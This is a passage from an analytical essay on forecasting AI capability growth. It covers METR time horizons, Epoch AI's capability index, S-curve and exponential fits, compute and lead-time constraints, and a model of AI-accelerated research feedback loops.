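The dates in the table combine figures from before and after a correction. Until March 2026, METR's software included a penalty that made every success curve slightly too shallow. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), removing it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones. The 12-hour horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 is corrected, but the doubling times date from January and are uncorrected. The penalty had made growth look slightly too fast. The horizon doubled six times between GPT-4o, at about 5 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, at 320 minutes. Cutting the last value by 20% removes about a third of a doubling, which would lengthen an 89-day doubling time to about 94 days.

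Other reasonable choices have larger effects. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, so a developer could have trained on them. Anthropic told METR that it had not done so. On the private tasks alone, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 falls from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because the model did very well on a few public research-engineering tasks. Starting from the lower value would delay the projected date of a working-month horizon by about two months at the fastest doubling time and about five at the slowest.

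Another of METR's checks shows how loosely the data constrain the curve at long task lengths. METR recalculated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon as if the model had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, when it had failed a few. The horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the hypothetical results were better than the real ones. Removing the failures made the fitted curve steeper, so it crossed 50% at a shorter task length. The three-hour difference came entirely from failures on tasks of a few minutes, since the results on longer tasks were unchanged.

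### The break in the Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does not convert its scores into human time, which Nguyen and Fithian think makes them harder to interpret. Epoch AI reported in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year. The 20-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 would take two and a half years to cover at the earlier rate and 16 months at the later one.

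To look for a break of this kind, an analyst can fit a line that is allowed to bend once:

$$C(t) = a + b\,t + c\,\max(0,\; t - t_0).$$

The best score $C$ rises by $b$ points a year until the date $t_0$ and by $b + c$ points a year after it. For the ECI, $b$ would be about 8 and $c$ about 7. The analyst tries many values of $t_0$, keeps the one that fits best, and checks whether the bent line improves on the fit of a straight one by enough to justify the extra parameters. This check has to account for the search over $t_0$, because some choice of $t_0$ will improve the fit to noisy data even if the true trend is straight. One way to do this is to simulate many straight trends with the same amount of noise and count how often the best bend improves the fit at least as much as it did in the real data.

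Detecting a bend also requires enough data on both sides of it, which Kwa and colleagues lacked when they suspected a break in 2024. The LessWrong post *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR* notes that Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months after GPT-4 and was clearly more capable, yet METR's intervals for the two overlap substantially. If the measurements can barely separate models released more than a year apart, they can't date a change in the growth rate to within a few months.

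The faster growth in the ECI continued into 2026. Using data to September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the index had grown by 14 points a year since September 2024. If growth had fallen back to 8 points a year at the start of 2026, the average over those two years would have been closer to 12. The ECI and METR's time horizon use different tests, and both show faster growth from around 2024, so it is unlikely that METR's choice of tasks produced the whole acceleration. But they measure many of the same models, so they are not independent evidence about what those models' developers will do next.

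A forecaster who extrapolated the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) in early 2024 would have used about half the growth rate that followed, and she could not have predicted the acceleration from earlier scores. She would have needed perhaps a year of new scores to detect it, though looking at the inputs to AI development might have shortened that delay.

### Exponential, S-curve or something faster

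Kwa and colleagues chose an exponential trend because it fitted their 12 AI models very well with only two parameters, while a linear trend and a hyperbola fitted badly. They expected a more flexible curve to fit noise in the data. They also argued that a system able to complete every task a human expert can, however long, would have an infinite time horizon, so growth must eventually become faster than exponential if anyone builds such a system.

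Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), at the University of Pennsylvania, reached a different conclusion from the same data in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* They fitted an S-curve to the horizons of 15 leading models, the latest from November 2025. The curve's inflection point, where growth stops speeding up and begins to slow, was 6 June 2025, eight months before they published. The S-curve had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, which corresponds to typical errors of about 5 and 18 minutes.

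Most of this advantage comes from how Ge and colleagues measured error. METR's regression uses the logarithms of the horizons, so a 20% miss counts the same for every model. Ge and colleagues fitted the S-curve to the horizons themselves, so a 20% miss counts as 32 minutes on a 160-minute horizon but less than half a second on GPT-2's two-second horizon, which has practically no influence. Their curve therefore depends almost entirely on the last few models, whose horizons rose by roughly equal numbers of minutes, as they would in the middle of an S-curve.

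The fitted S-curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. METR's estimates at the time were 94 minutes for o3, from April 2025, and 109 minutes for Grok 4, from July, so the ceiling must be about three and a half hours. METR had already put Claude Opus 4.5, which is not among the 15 models, at 4 hours 49 minutes. Later in February 2026 it added Claude Opus 4.6, which has a horizon of 12 hours even after the March correction, and the lower end of its interval is 5 hours. The simple S-curve was therefore wrong within weeks. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026) says that models released by OpenAI and Anthropic on the day the preprint appeared debunked it "in real time".

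That reply does not address the preprint's second model, in which Ge and colleagues suggest that capability is what a model learns in its basic training multiplied by what later training in step-by-step reasoning adds. Each factor follows its own S-curve. They estimate that the first passed its inflection point in November 2024 and that the second would do so in June 2026. Total growth can continue as old techniques level off, but only if new ones arrive. Their projection stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens, so results from February's models could not refute it.

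In the theory behind this second model, Ge and colleagues prove that a product of evenly spaced S-curves grows exponentially and then levels off. But the product's percentage growth rate can only fall, as one component after another slows down, whereas METR and Epoch AI both found that growth sped up in 2024. The version Ge and colleagues fitted to the data avoids this problem by switching on the reasoning component only for models trained to reason, so someone had to know about the new technique and add it by hand.

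Ge and colleagues acknowledge that they tested their curves only on the data they had fitted, and that they used more parameters than METR did. They consider continued exponential growth plausible but wanted to show that the case for it is fragile. They think the forecast depends on whether to expect another breakthrough as large as reasoning, which one can judge only with knowledge of the field. Here they agree with Popper that a trend lasts only as long as its conditions.

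In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) fitted four shapes for the growth of ability, using the same statistical model of the tasks each time: a straight line (which means an exponential time horizon), two curves that bend upwards and one that levels off. All four predicted the test results almost equally well, but their forecasts differed widely, and the curve that levels off almost never reached a one-month horizon. Thomas Kwa of METR replied that some shapes would fit better than others if the data included older models, back to GPT-2. Moss added those models and found that the four shapes still did about equally well, although all of them fitted a visible kink in the data poorly.

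### Why the past cannot settle the shape

Suppose the horizon $h$ follows an S-curve with ceiling $K$, and let $E(t)$ be the exponential that the curve resembles in its early years. Then

$$h(t) = \frac{E(t)}{1 + E(t)/K}, \qquad \frac{h(t)}{E(t)} = 1 - \frac{h(t)}{K}.$$

The S-curve falls below the exponential by a percentage equal to the share of the ceiling it has reached. At 5% of the ceiling it is 5% below, which nobody could detect when METR's intervals often extend by a factor of two in each direction. The gap reaches a factor of two only at half the ceiling, when the horizon can double just once more. Combining results from several models would reveal the bend somewhat sooner, but most of the growth would still be over by then.

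This table compares three curves that are all at 12 hours today and have been doubling about every four months. One has a ceiling of 100 hours, one has a ceiling of 1,000 hours, and one has no ceiling.

| | Ceiling of 100 hours | Ceiling of 1,000 hours | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years ago | 13 minutes | 11 minutes | 11 minutes |
| One year ago | 1.7 hours | 1.5 hours | 1.5 hours |
| Today | 12 hours | 12 hours | 12 hours |
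| In one year | 52 hours | 89 hours | 96 hours |
| In two years | 90 hours | 437 hours | 768 hours |
| In three years | 99 hours | 861 hours | 6,144 hours |

The curves differ by at most about 14% over the past two years, but two years from now the highest is more than eight times the lowest. A three-year forecast therefore depends almost completely on whether there is a ceiling of 1,000 hours or no ceiling, though this hardly affects a forecast for next year.

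Faster-than-exponential growth can also be hard to distinguish from exponential growth at first. Suppose the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The horizon would then grow without limit within 40 months. But the first three doublings would finish only about a month earlier than under steady exponential growth, and ordinary differences between models could hide that gap.

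METR's figures of 196, 131 and 89 days would fit such a curve, but they would also fit a single jump to a faster rate in 2024 or a temporary boost. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, another LessWrong post, treats the faster pace as real but predicts that it will slow in 2026 or 2027, once a new form of training takes up a sizeable share of compute spending. That forecast comes from an argument about inputs, because it could not be derived from the horizons alone.

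### The ceiling on measurement

New models ought to settle the dispute, but METR has almost run out of tasks to measure them with. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs both shorter and longer tasks, including many that the model fails. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the enlarged suite as nearly saturated. The suite has 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more, and METR timed people on only five of them. No task in the suite is longer than 30 hours.

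An early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached the limit of what METR's tasks can measure in May 2026. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, citing a report in The Decoder, gives its time horizon as "at least 16 hours", with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, and says that only 5 of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more. METR published figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 but did not consider them robust. Nguyen and Fithian wrote in October that the chart had ended with Mythos.

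With so few tasks, the choice of each one matters. Moss estimated that a task one standard deviation harder for AI than the average task of the same human length is as hard as a typical task nearly five times as long. Five tasks could easily all be harder than average, or all easier. The estimated lengths are also uncertain, and METR found that only 80% of such estimates come within a factor of four of the true value. The longest tasks in the suite are the most likely to have overestimated lengths, because overestimating a task's length can put it in the longest group.

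The shortage of tasks began before Mythos. According to *How to game the METR plot*, a LessWrong critique, METR's data had just 14 tasks between one and four hours, the range in which frontier models advanced during 2025. The task topics were public, so a lab could improve its position on the chart by training on similar work, even by accident.

Extending the scale takes more human work as models improve, because the tasks must be longer. If four people each attempted 20 tasks that take a working month, they would work more than 13,000 hours, about five times the total for the original paper. Realistic tasks of that length would also be hard to score automatically.

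Forecasters who follow METR's advice have to leave out the newest models. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of AI coding tools, extends METR's trend to horizons of a working month and a working year, and drops every model measured above 16 hours. Dropping them is sensible because those values are unreliable, but it also means that a sudden jump in the horizon would never enter the fit. Removing models because they scored too high can make growth look slower than it is. METR can't yet make the measurements that could show whether growth has levelled off since July 2026, as Ge and colleagues projected.

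The ECI is less exposed to this problem because Epoch AI can add harder benchmarks and link them to the old ones through models tested on both. Its scores can keep rising, but they don't show whether a model could do a month's work.

### Tasks that AI cannot yet do

Kwa and colleagues rated their tasks on 16 features that make work messy, such as unclear goals, irreversible mistakes and other people to coordinate with, to see how closely the suite resembled real work. The average task had about three of these features and none had more than eight, while they thought writing a good research paper would have between nine and fifteen. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved about as fast on them as on the tidy ones. This gives some support to extending the trend beyond the suite, but the suite did not include the messiest work.

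Erdil's objection to extrapolation concerns tasks that AI cannot do at all, and METR's early data include an example. On METR's main set of software tasks, which take a person from one minute to 30 hours, GPT-3 succeeded 0% of the time, GPT-3.5 about 1%, GPT-4 23% and o3 65%. Someone fitting a line to the first two scores in 2022 would have predicted that success was decades away. METR could draw a trend through those early years only because it later wrote 66 tasks that take a person a few seconds each, on which GPT-3 scored 65%.

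The time horizon thus avoids Erdil's objection where long tasks resemble short ones that AI can already do, but it doesn't help where no model can do even the short versions. Erdil mentions robotics and remote office work, which had no good benchmarks in March 2025. All systems would have scored near zero on any benchmark, and a straight line through such scores might have implied that success was centuries away.

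Erdil thinks economists have made this mistake repeatedly. In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne assumed that computers could do only what programmers could spell out as rules, but neural networks soon learned tasks for which nobody could write the rules. Later authors described AI as a machine for making predictions, just before it began to generate text and images. Erdil thinks Daron Acemoglu's 2024 forecast makes the same mistake. Acemoglu multiplied the share of tasks exposed to language models (about 20%), the part of these worth automating (23%) and the saving on each (about 15%), and concluded that AI would add roughly 0.7% to output over ten years. Erdil considers this reasonable for a somewhat better language model, but he expects most of the gains to come from work outside that 20%.

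Erdil's alternative starts from the computation done by the human brain. He estimates that the brain performs about $10^{15}$ operations a second, and that everything it learns by the age of 30 takes about $10^{24}$ operations, a total that leading AI models had already passed. Developers still lack an equally efficient way of learning. Evolution produced one, and physical limits suggest that this took no more than $10^{45}$ operations. Erdil supposes that developers have so far used at most $10^{30}$, and that the total they need is equally likely to fall within any of the 15 factors of ten between $10^{30}$ and $10^{45}$. If their total compute grows 1,000-fold by 2030, they will cover three of the 15, which gives a 20% chance of success. He halves this to 10% to allow for errors in his reasoning.

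The result is rough and depends heavily on the assumption that every factor of ten is equally likely. Erdil doesn't need a trend in capability, but he does extrapolate 1,000-fold growth in compute by 2030. If compute grew only 100-fold by then, the 20% would fall to 13%.

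## Models that predict capability from its inputs

Erdil's estimate depends on how fast compute grows and uses no trend in capability. Other forecasters have built fuller models of this kind, which treat capability as a function of compute, data and research effort. Like any functional law, such a model gives a date only if the forecaster supplies a future path for each input. Her beliefs about conditions such as finance and chip supply affect that date through the paths she chooses.

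### A law without dates

The scaling law for loss is the simplest of these functions. In its fuller form it has two inputs, the number of parameters $N$ (the adjustable numbers inside the network) and the number of tokens $D$ in the training text:

$$L(N,D) = L_\infty + u\,N^{-p} + v\,D^{-q}.$$

Training takes roughly $6ND$ operations, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute can train a larger network only by using less text. If the developer always chooses the best split between network size and text, loss depends on compute alone, and the exponent $b$ of the compute-only law equals $pq/(p+q)$. For example, if $p$ and $q$ are both 0.3, $b$ is 0.15, and doubling compute cuts the removable loss by about 10%.

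Lu (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI*, calls this law static, because it gives the compute needed for a certain loss but not the date when anyone will have that compute. To add dates, Lu assumes that developers use the same amount of energy every year while the compute they get from it doubles $s$ times a year. After $t$ years, their cumulative compute is

$$\frac{C(t)}{C_0} = 1 + \frac{2^{st}-1}{s \ln 2}.$$

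With Lu's exponent of 0.063, 63% of the removable loss remains after ten years if efficiency doubles every year, 75% if it doubles every two years, and 86% if it never improves. Lu's version gives dates only because it assumes a trend in efficiency, so the forecaster is still extrapolating.

### Epoch AI's Direct Approach

In 2023 Epoch AI used a scaling law to forecast transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, the post that introduced this "Direct Approach", describes it as a very speculative framework. Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* explains the method step by step.

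The method assumes that an AI is as good at science as a human scientist if a judge can't tell their scientific writing apart. The judge reads token by token until she is 90% sure which of them wrote the text. On average, each token provides evidence equal to the model's removable loss, so halving that loss doubles the text she has to read. If the removable loss is 0.001 per token, in natural-log units, an ideal judge who starts from even odds needs about 2,200 tokens. Human judges use evidence less efficiently, so Epoch AI multiplies the length by a "slowdown factor". With a factor of 10, the AI would pass as human for about 22,000 tokens.

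The forecaster then sets a threshold, such as the length of a typical scientific paper, and uses the scaling law to find how much training compute an AI needs to pass as human over a text of that length. Epoch AI treats this amount as an upper bound, since an AI might transform science without imitating scientists perfectly. To convert compute into dates, the forecaster projects spending on training runs, operations per dollar, and algorithmic efficiency. The efficiency projection starts from the rate measured in computer vision, about 2.5x a year. The result was a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2025, 50% by 2033 and 79% by 2100.

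Epoch AI measured neither the threshold nor the slowdown factor, although the forecast is sensitive to both. If $b$ is 0.15, an AI that has to pass as human for ten times as much text needs nearly five million times as much compute. That is about 11 years of compute growth at 4x a year, not counting improvements in algorithms.

Changing the input paths also changes the date. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* reports that an online version of the model with Epoch AI's default inputs gave a 70% chance of transformative AI by 2050. It then substitutes forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which brought together subject experts and superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests. The model gave 53% by 2070 with the superforecasters' inputs and 65% with the experts' inputs. When asked directly about transformative AI by 2070, the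 superforecasters answered 3.75% and the experts 16%.

Slower growth in inputs can't explain that gap, because the model already used the forecasters' own figures for some inputs. Most of the forecasters presumably doubted that a low enough loss would lead to transformative AI. Epoch AI had doubts too. Its *Direct Approach interactive model* warns that the outputs illustrate what well-informed extrapolation would predict, not its authors' all-things-considered views.

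### Time horizon as a function of compute

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, by Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker, starts from a capability that METR has measured and so doesn't need a threshold of this kind. It has two equations:

$$Y = F(AC), \qquad \frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}.$$

$Y$ is the 50% time horizon and $C$ is training compute. $A$ measures the quality of the algorithms, so if $A$ doubles, a developer can reach the same horizon with half the compute. The product $AC$ is called effective compute. In the second equation, developers improve their algorithms by running experiments, which use compute $E$. A larger $\lambda$ means that extra experiments help more, and a larger $\beta$ means that the difficulty of finding good ideas rises more quickly as algorithms improve.

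Dividing the second equation by $A$ shows that the growth rate of $A$ is proportional to $E^{\lambda}/A^{\beta}$. If experimental compute grows steadily, this ratio settles at a constant value, because faster progress raises $A$ and makes the next ideas harder to find. In that steady state,

$$g_A = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\, g_E,$$

where $g$ stands for a growth rate in logarithms. Whitfill and colleagues calculate that algorithmic progress gets halfway back to the steady state within months of a change, so they ignore the transition.

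Let $\gamma$ be the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. If training and experimental compute both grow at rate $g$, the horizon grows at

$$g_Y = \gamma\left(1+\frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right) g.$$

METR found that the horizon had grown at a steady rate since 2019, and OpenAI's total research compute appeared to have grown steadily too. If both rates are constant, $\gamma$ must also be constant, which makes $F$ a power law. The horizon's growth rate is then proportional to that of compute, so if compute grows half as fast, the horizon does too.

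The paper puts $\gamma$ at about 0.454 and takes a value of about 0.95 for $\lambda/\beta$ from work on OpenAI. With these values, compute growth of 4x a year gives a time horizon that doubles every 206 days, almost exactly METR's figure of 207. At 2x a year, it would double every 413 days. The close match is partly luck, because the estimates are rough. The paper's own estimate of algorithmic progress is 3.5x a year, with a 95% interval of 1.9x to 37x.

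Whitfill and colleagues checked whether $\gamma$ is constant using two model families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models in each family differ in size but share nearly the same algorithms, so compute varies while $A$ stays fixed. They inferred most time horizons from benchmark scores but measured Llama's directly on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does. They fitted a single slope to 30 data points covering about four orders of magnitude of compute. Differences in compute explained 90.6% of the variation within each combination of family and benchmark.

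The horizons of the largest models fell a little below the line. One reason may be that Meta trained all the Llama models on the same text, which was too little for the largest to make full use of their compute. Adjusting for this with the scaling law for loss raised the share explained to 94.9%. The researchers don't consider the result decisive, since it rests on two model families and still shows some flattening.

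### The forecast and its variants

To make a forecast with the model, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's projection of its compute spending to 2030, as reported by The Information in September 2025. After 2030 they kept spending growth at its 2029–2030 rate, and they assumed that operations per dollar would keep improving at the 2018–2025 pace. On this path, compute growth slows from about 2028, and models reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 if the trend continues. At 80% reliability they reach it seven years later than the trend implies, because more of the growth has to happen after the slowdown.

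An appendix adds human researchers as an input. If they account for about two-thirds of research effort and OpenAI's staff keeps growing 1.6x a year, halving the growth of compute cuts the growth of the horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. Staff growth might slow along with compute growth, since the same investors pay for both.

Another variant lets $\gamma$ fall as compute rises, as the flattening in the Llama and Qwen data suggests it might. This curve explains 97.2% of the variation. Under it, a slowdown delays a one-week horizon by seven years instead of two. The paper therefore treats its main delay estimates as lower bounds if returns to compute diminish.

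The model also assumes that training and experiments keep fixed shares of research compute. In 2024 OpenAI used about 10% of its research compute for final training runs, so it could have made those runs up to ten times larger without buying more chips. If training compute grew 5x a year, a tenfold increase would take 17 months. OpenAI would then have no compute left for experiments, and training compute could grow no faster than total research compute.

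### What two steady trends can't show

Compute and the time horizon both grew steadily, so their histories fit several explanations. Suppose algorithms improve at 3.7x a year whatever happens to experimental compute, perhaps because researchers learn from one another at a fairly constant rate. This version fits the past equally well, but it gives different forecasts when compute slows:

| Growth of compute | Horizon doubles every: algorithms depend on compute | Horizon doubles every: algorithms improve regardless |
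|---|---|---|
| 4x a year | 206 days | 206 days |
| 2x a year | 413 days | 277 days |
| None | No growth | 423 days |

The Llama and Qwen results can't show which column is right, because they test how the horizon responds to training compute when algorithms are fixed, while the columns differ in how algorithms respond to experimental compute. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that their check doesn't distinguish their model from others in which $\gamma$ is constant. A laboratory could test the difference by giving some of its teams less compute than others.

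The assumption of steady growth has also become harder to defend. With compute growing 5x a year, the model gives a doubling time of 178 days, twice the 89 days METR found for models since 2024. Compute would have to grow about 25x a year to produce the 89-day doubling time by itself, but Epoch AI's estimates of OpenAI's research spending imply that its research compute grew only about 2.6x between 2024 and 2025. Something other than compute must have contributed, whether new training methods, AI help with research or changes in METR's tasks.

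More recent values also weaken the forecast for one-month tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 12 hours in February 2026. Even if the horizon doubles only every 196 days, the slowest of the three doubling times METR published in January 2026, it would reach one month at 50% reliability in early 2028, about when the projected slowdown begins. This removes most of the four-year delay without changing the model or the spending path. A slowdown in 2028 would still delay later milestones, including a one-month horizon at 80% reliability.

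The spending path is out of date as well. You and Bye (2026) report in *An update on AI's most important number* that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $13 billion to more than $40 billion in the year to August 2026. In November Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's compute spending was growing 3x a year, up from its 2025 estimate of 2.2x. If the slowdown starts in 2029 or 2030 instead of 2028, every later milestone arrives sooner. A forecaster can keep the same functional law but has to update the forecast whenever the companies revise their plans.

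Inputs can also reveal changes that a capability series doesn't show. In Gan's model of an AI pause, the time a country six months behind would need to catch up in secret falls from 12 months to 5.7 months over two years, while a chart of capability would stay flat.

### Which inputs could slow

Investment in compute takes longer to produce results as projects get bigger. Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho develop this argument in Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025). Investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold expansion at once, because they don't know what it will earn. They would rather fund perhaps a tenfold expansion, wait to see how well the resulting models sell, and then decide on the next. The wait includes the lead time, which runs from planning a project to deploying the model:

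| Investment in compute | What the company needs | Estimated lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rented chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Its own chips | About 6 months |
| $3 billion | A new data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | A very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | A major upgrade to a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | A new leading-edge chip factory | 4–5 years |

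Edelman and Ho estimate that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year of lead time. When they wrote, OpenAI probably had more than $15 billion worth of compute. If that stock kept growing 2.2x a year, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive in about 2030, but they expect lead times to delay it by about five years.

The size of this delay is uncertain. When they discuss their uncertainty, Edelman and Ho say a tenfold increase might add four months instead of eight, but the eight-month figure doesn't match their main estimate of a year. Some companies also build much faster than the table suggests. xAI finished the first phase of Colossus in 122 days, while such a project typically takes one to two years. The projection covers a company's whole stock of compute, and Edelman and Ho expected that training runs could keep growing 5x a year for another year or two as companies gave training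 a larger share of that stock. OpenAI's spending has so far grown faster than the projection's starting rate, so the slowdown is not yet visible in its spending.

Lead times also make near-term forecasts of compute easier. If a very large data centre takes two or three years to build, most of those that will open in 2028 are already under construction or in planning. Forecasters can count them, as Epoch AI does in projecting the largest sites through 2028, and so rely less on extrapolation. There are few sites to count yet for 2032, so forecasts for that year depend more on extrapolation.

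In 2024 Epoch AI examined whether physical limits would stop compute growth before 2030 and concluded that a training run of about $2 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP would probably be feasible by then. It found that power would likely be the first constraint, followed by chip manufacturing. Starting from Grok 4, training compute would reach that size in spring 2029 if it grew 5x a year, and near the end of 2029 if it grew 4x a year. By these estimates the trend can continue for most of the decade, but with little margin.

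Later figures show continued growth in both inputs. Epoch AI reported in July 2026 that AI computing was drawing tens of gigawatts worldwide, comparable to New York State's power use. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the computing power of the TPUs (Google's AI chips) that Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. Companies also need chips to serve customers, and Epoch AI found in May that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. A laboratory could therefore own more chips every year and still struggle to find enough for research.

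Very large training runs also have to move data between chips, which can leave the chips idle. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimated that this would sharply reduce efficiency once runs were about 100 times larger than they were at the time. Nvidia's H100 reached that point at a smaller scale than the older A100, because its arithmetic speed had improved more than its memory and connections. A forecaster who extended only the trend in arithmetic speed would have missed this drop in efficiency.

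Data could become scarce too. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, predicts that developers will run short of natural text around the time that growth in training compute slows. It estimates the growth of the largest training systems at 3.55x a year between 2022 and 2026. Developers can partly replace text with practice tasks that a computer can check, but these suit programming better than work without a clear right answer.

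Capital may matter most towards 2030. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, so their compute can grow faster than the world total while they take a larger share. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out that this can't continue for long. If the three started at 25% and grew 4x a year while the world total grew 2.5x, they would be using all of it within three years. Their growth would then have to slow to 2.5x a year unless chip production sped up, and companies' capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

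In Whitfill and colleagues' model, a fall in growth from 4x to 2.5x would lengthen the horizon's doubling time from 206 days to about 312. This would be a lasting growth shock, even though nothing had gone wrong at any company.

### The case for a straight line

A forecaster might still do better to ignore these models and extend the trend. Someone who modelled the obstacles facing chip makers in 1990 would probably have expected Moore's law to slow long before it did. In 1986, researchers had demonstrated the basis of extreme ultraviolet lithography, which now prints the finest chip features, but few people could have predicted when it would work in a factory. Obstacles are often visible years before their solutions, so a forecast built from known obstacles tends to be too pessimistic.

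In an informal fit to semiconductor data up to 2010, the calendar year predicted progress slightly better than cumulative investment did, and cumulative investment did better than annual revenue and investment. This is weak support, since it comes from a chart that Claude generated for an online discussion, but it agrees with Lafond and colleagues' finding that knowing future production barely improved forecasts made with Wright's law.

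On this view, a trend breaks only if investment collapses or AI begins to speed up research enormously. One objection is that if a large change in investment would break the trend, a moderate change should bend it. Defenders of straight-line extrapolation reply that many forces affect progress at once. Some problems get harder while better tools make others easier, and these effects usually cancel out unless one is very large.

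Nobody has explained why they should cancel out exactly, although better chips do help engineers design the next generation. The comparison with semiconductors also has a weakness, because chipmakers keep gaining experience from production even when output stops growing, whereas a model's capability depends directly on how much compute its developer used. If the largest training run stopped growing, only better algorithms could improve the next model, and those may also depend on compute.

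Extrapolating in a straight line is therefore most convincing while inputs keep growing at roughly their past rate, as they did for most of the technologies Farmer and Lafond studied. It is less convincing for the years after 2028, when inputs such as training time, the laboratories' share of the world's chips, and capital may approach limits at about the same time.

### When AI becomes an input

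Whitfill and colleagues leave out the possibility that AI does the research. They assume that experimental compute is the bottleneck, so more research labour alone, human or artificial, can't speed up algorithmic progress. Whitfill also co-authored *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which describes a loop in which more capable AI increases research effort, research improves algorithms, and better algorithms make AI more capable.

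They ask when this loop would produce a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which progress keeps speeding up even if human labour and compute stop growing. Each link in the loop has an elasticity, the percentage change in its output when its input rises by 1%. The acceleration sustains itself if the product of the elasticities is greater than one:

$$r \times e \times s > 1.$$

Here $r$ is the effect of research effort on algorithmic efficiency, $e$ is the effect of capability on research effort, and $s$ is the effect of algorithmic efficiency on capability. The paper measures capability with the ECI, treating an extra point as one unit of logarithmic growth. It sets $r$ at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. It sets $s$ at 6.5, which means about 15% more algorithmic efficiency adds one ECI point.

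The threshold for $e$ is 15% per ECI point. If one more point makes researchers 15% more productive, their extra work eventually improves algorithms by 15%, which adds another point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would reach this threshold if upgrading from 4.7 to 4.8 raised research productivity by 15%.

To estimate the actual effect, Cunningham and colleagues start from the launch of the coding agent Claude Code in February 2025, when studies had not shown that AI clearly sped up engineering. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than the model Anthropic released alongside Claude Code, and Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded, which is below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely an overestimate,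 and faster work by engineers doesn't speed up the whole research effort by the same amount.

Other reasonable choices give a different answer:

- If all of the fourfold gain came in the last 8 points instead of building up over 16, the effect would now be 17% a point, above the threshold.
- If algorithms improve 10x a year, as another estimate cited in the paper suggests, $r$ is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7%.
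- If research effort now grows 10x a year while algorithms still improve 3x, the threshold rises to about 32%.

OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If that much extra effort produced only the usual rate of improvement, the returns to research would be lower than those assumed in the model.

The loop also amplifies gains below the threshold. At 9% per point, an ECI point gained from a larger cluster eventually leads to about 0.6 of another point, which leads to a further 0.3, and the total approaches 2.4 points. Capability can therefore grow faster than compute alone would explain, even without self-sustaining acceleration. If the loop's strength stayed constant, a slowdown in all the outside inputs would still slow long-run growth in proportion, as in the model without feedback. Above the threshold,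 that proportional relation no longer holds, and progress could speed up even if compute stayed constant.

The loop could weaken as it runs if AI improves only some parts of model training. If two steps each use half the compute and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient, total compute falls by 45%. Even eliminating that step's compute entirely would cut the original total by only half. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt". AI might also improve faster at tasks with answers that a computer can check, such as optimising code, than at the rest of research or at most economically useful work.

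Compute could still be the limit if new algorithms pay off only in large models. Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, identifies this as a key disagreement about whether software improvements alone could cause an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that algorithms for pre-training have improved 2.5x a year at the frontier but only 1.5x a year for small models. They illustrate an extreme version with

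$$\text{capability} = \min(A, T) \times T,$$

where $T$ is training compute. Once $A$ exceeds $T$, better algorithms add nothing until the developer has more compute. A forecaster who believed something close to this would need to watch compute even if AI did all the research.

Revenue creates another feedback loop, because more capable models earn more money, which pays for more compute. Whitfill and colleagues took the spending path as given, but it depends partly on the capability they were forecasting. The slowdown could therefore come later if progress is faster, or sooner if models disappoint.

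Two of the authors, writing for METR (2026), call the calibration very loose and intend it as a first draft. They do not find the evidence for any one bottleneck overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. To narrow the range, they would need to know how fast algorithms are improving inside the laboratories, how each laboratory divides its research budget, and how many technical advances come from AI. There is no public data on how much of those budgets goes to running AI researchers.

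## What supply shocks did to technology trends

Older technologies provide some evidence of what happens to a trend when one of its inputs runs short, because wars, floods and shortages interrupted the fall in their costs on known dates. AI's record can't provide this evidence because its growth has been steady.

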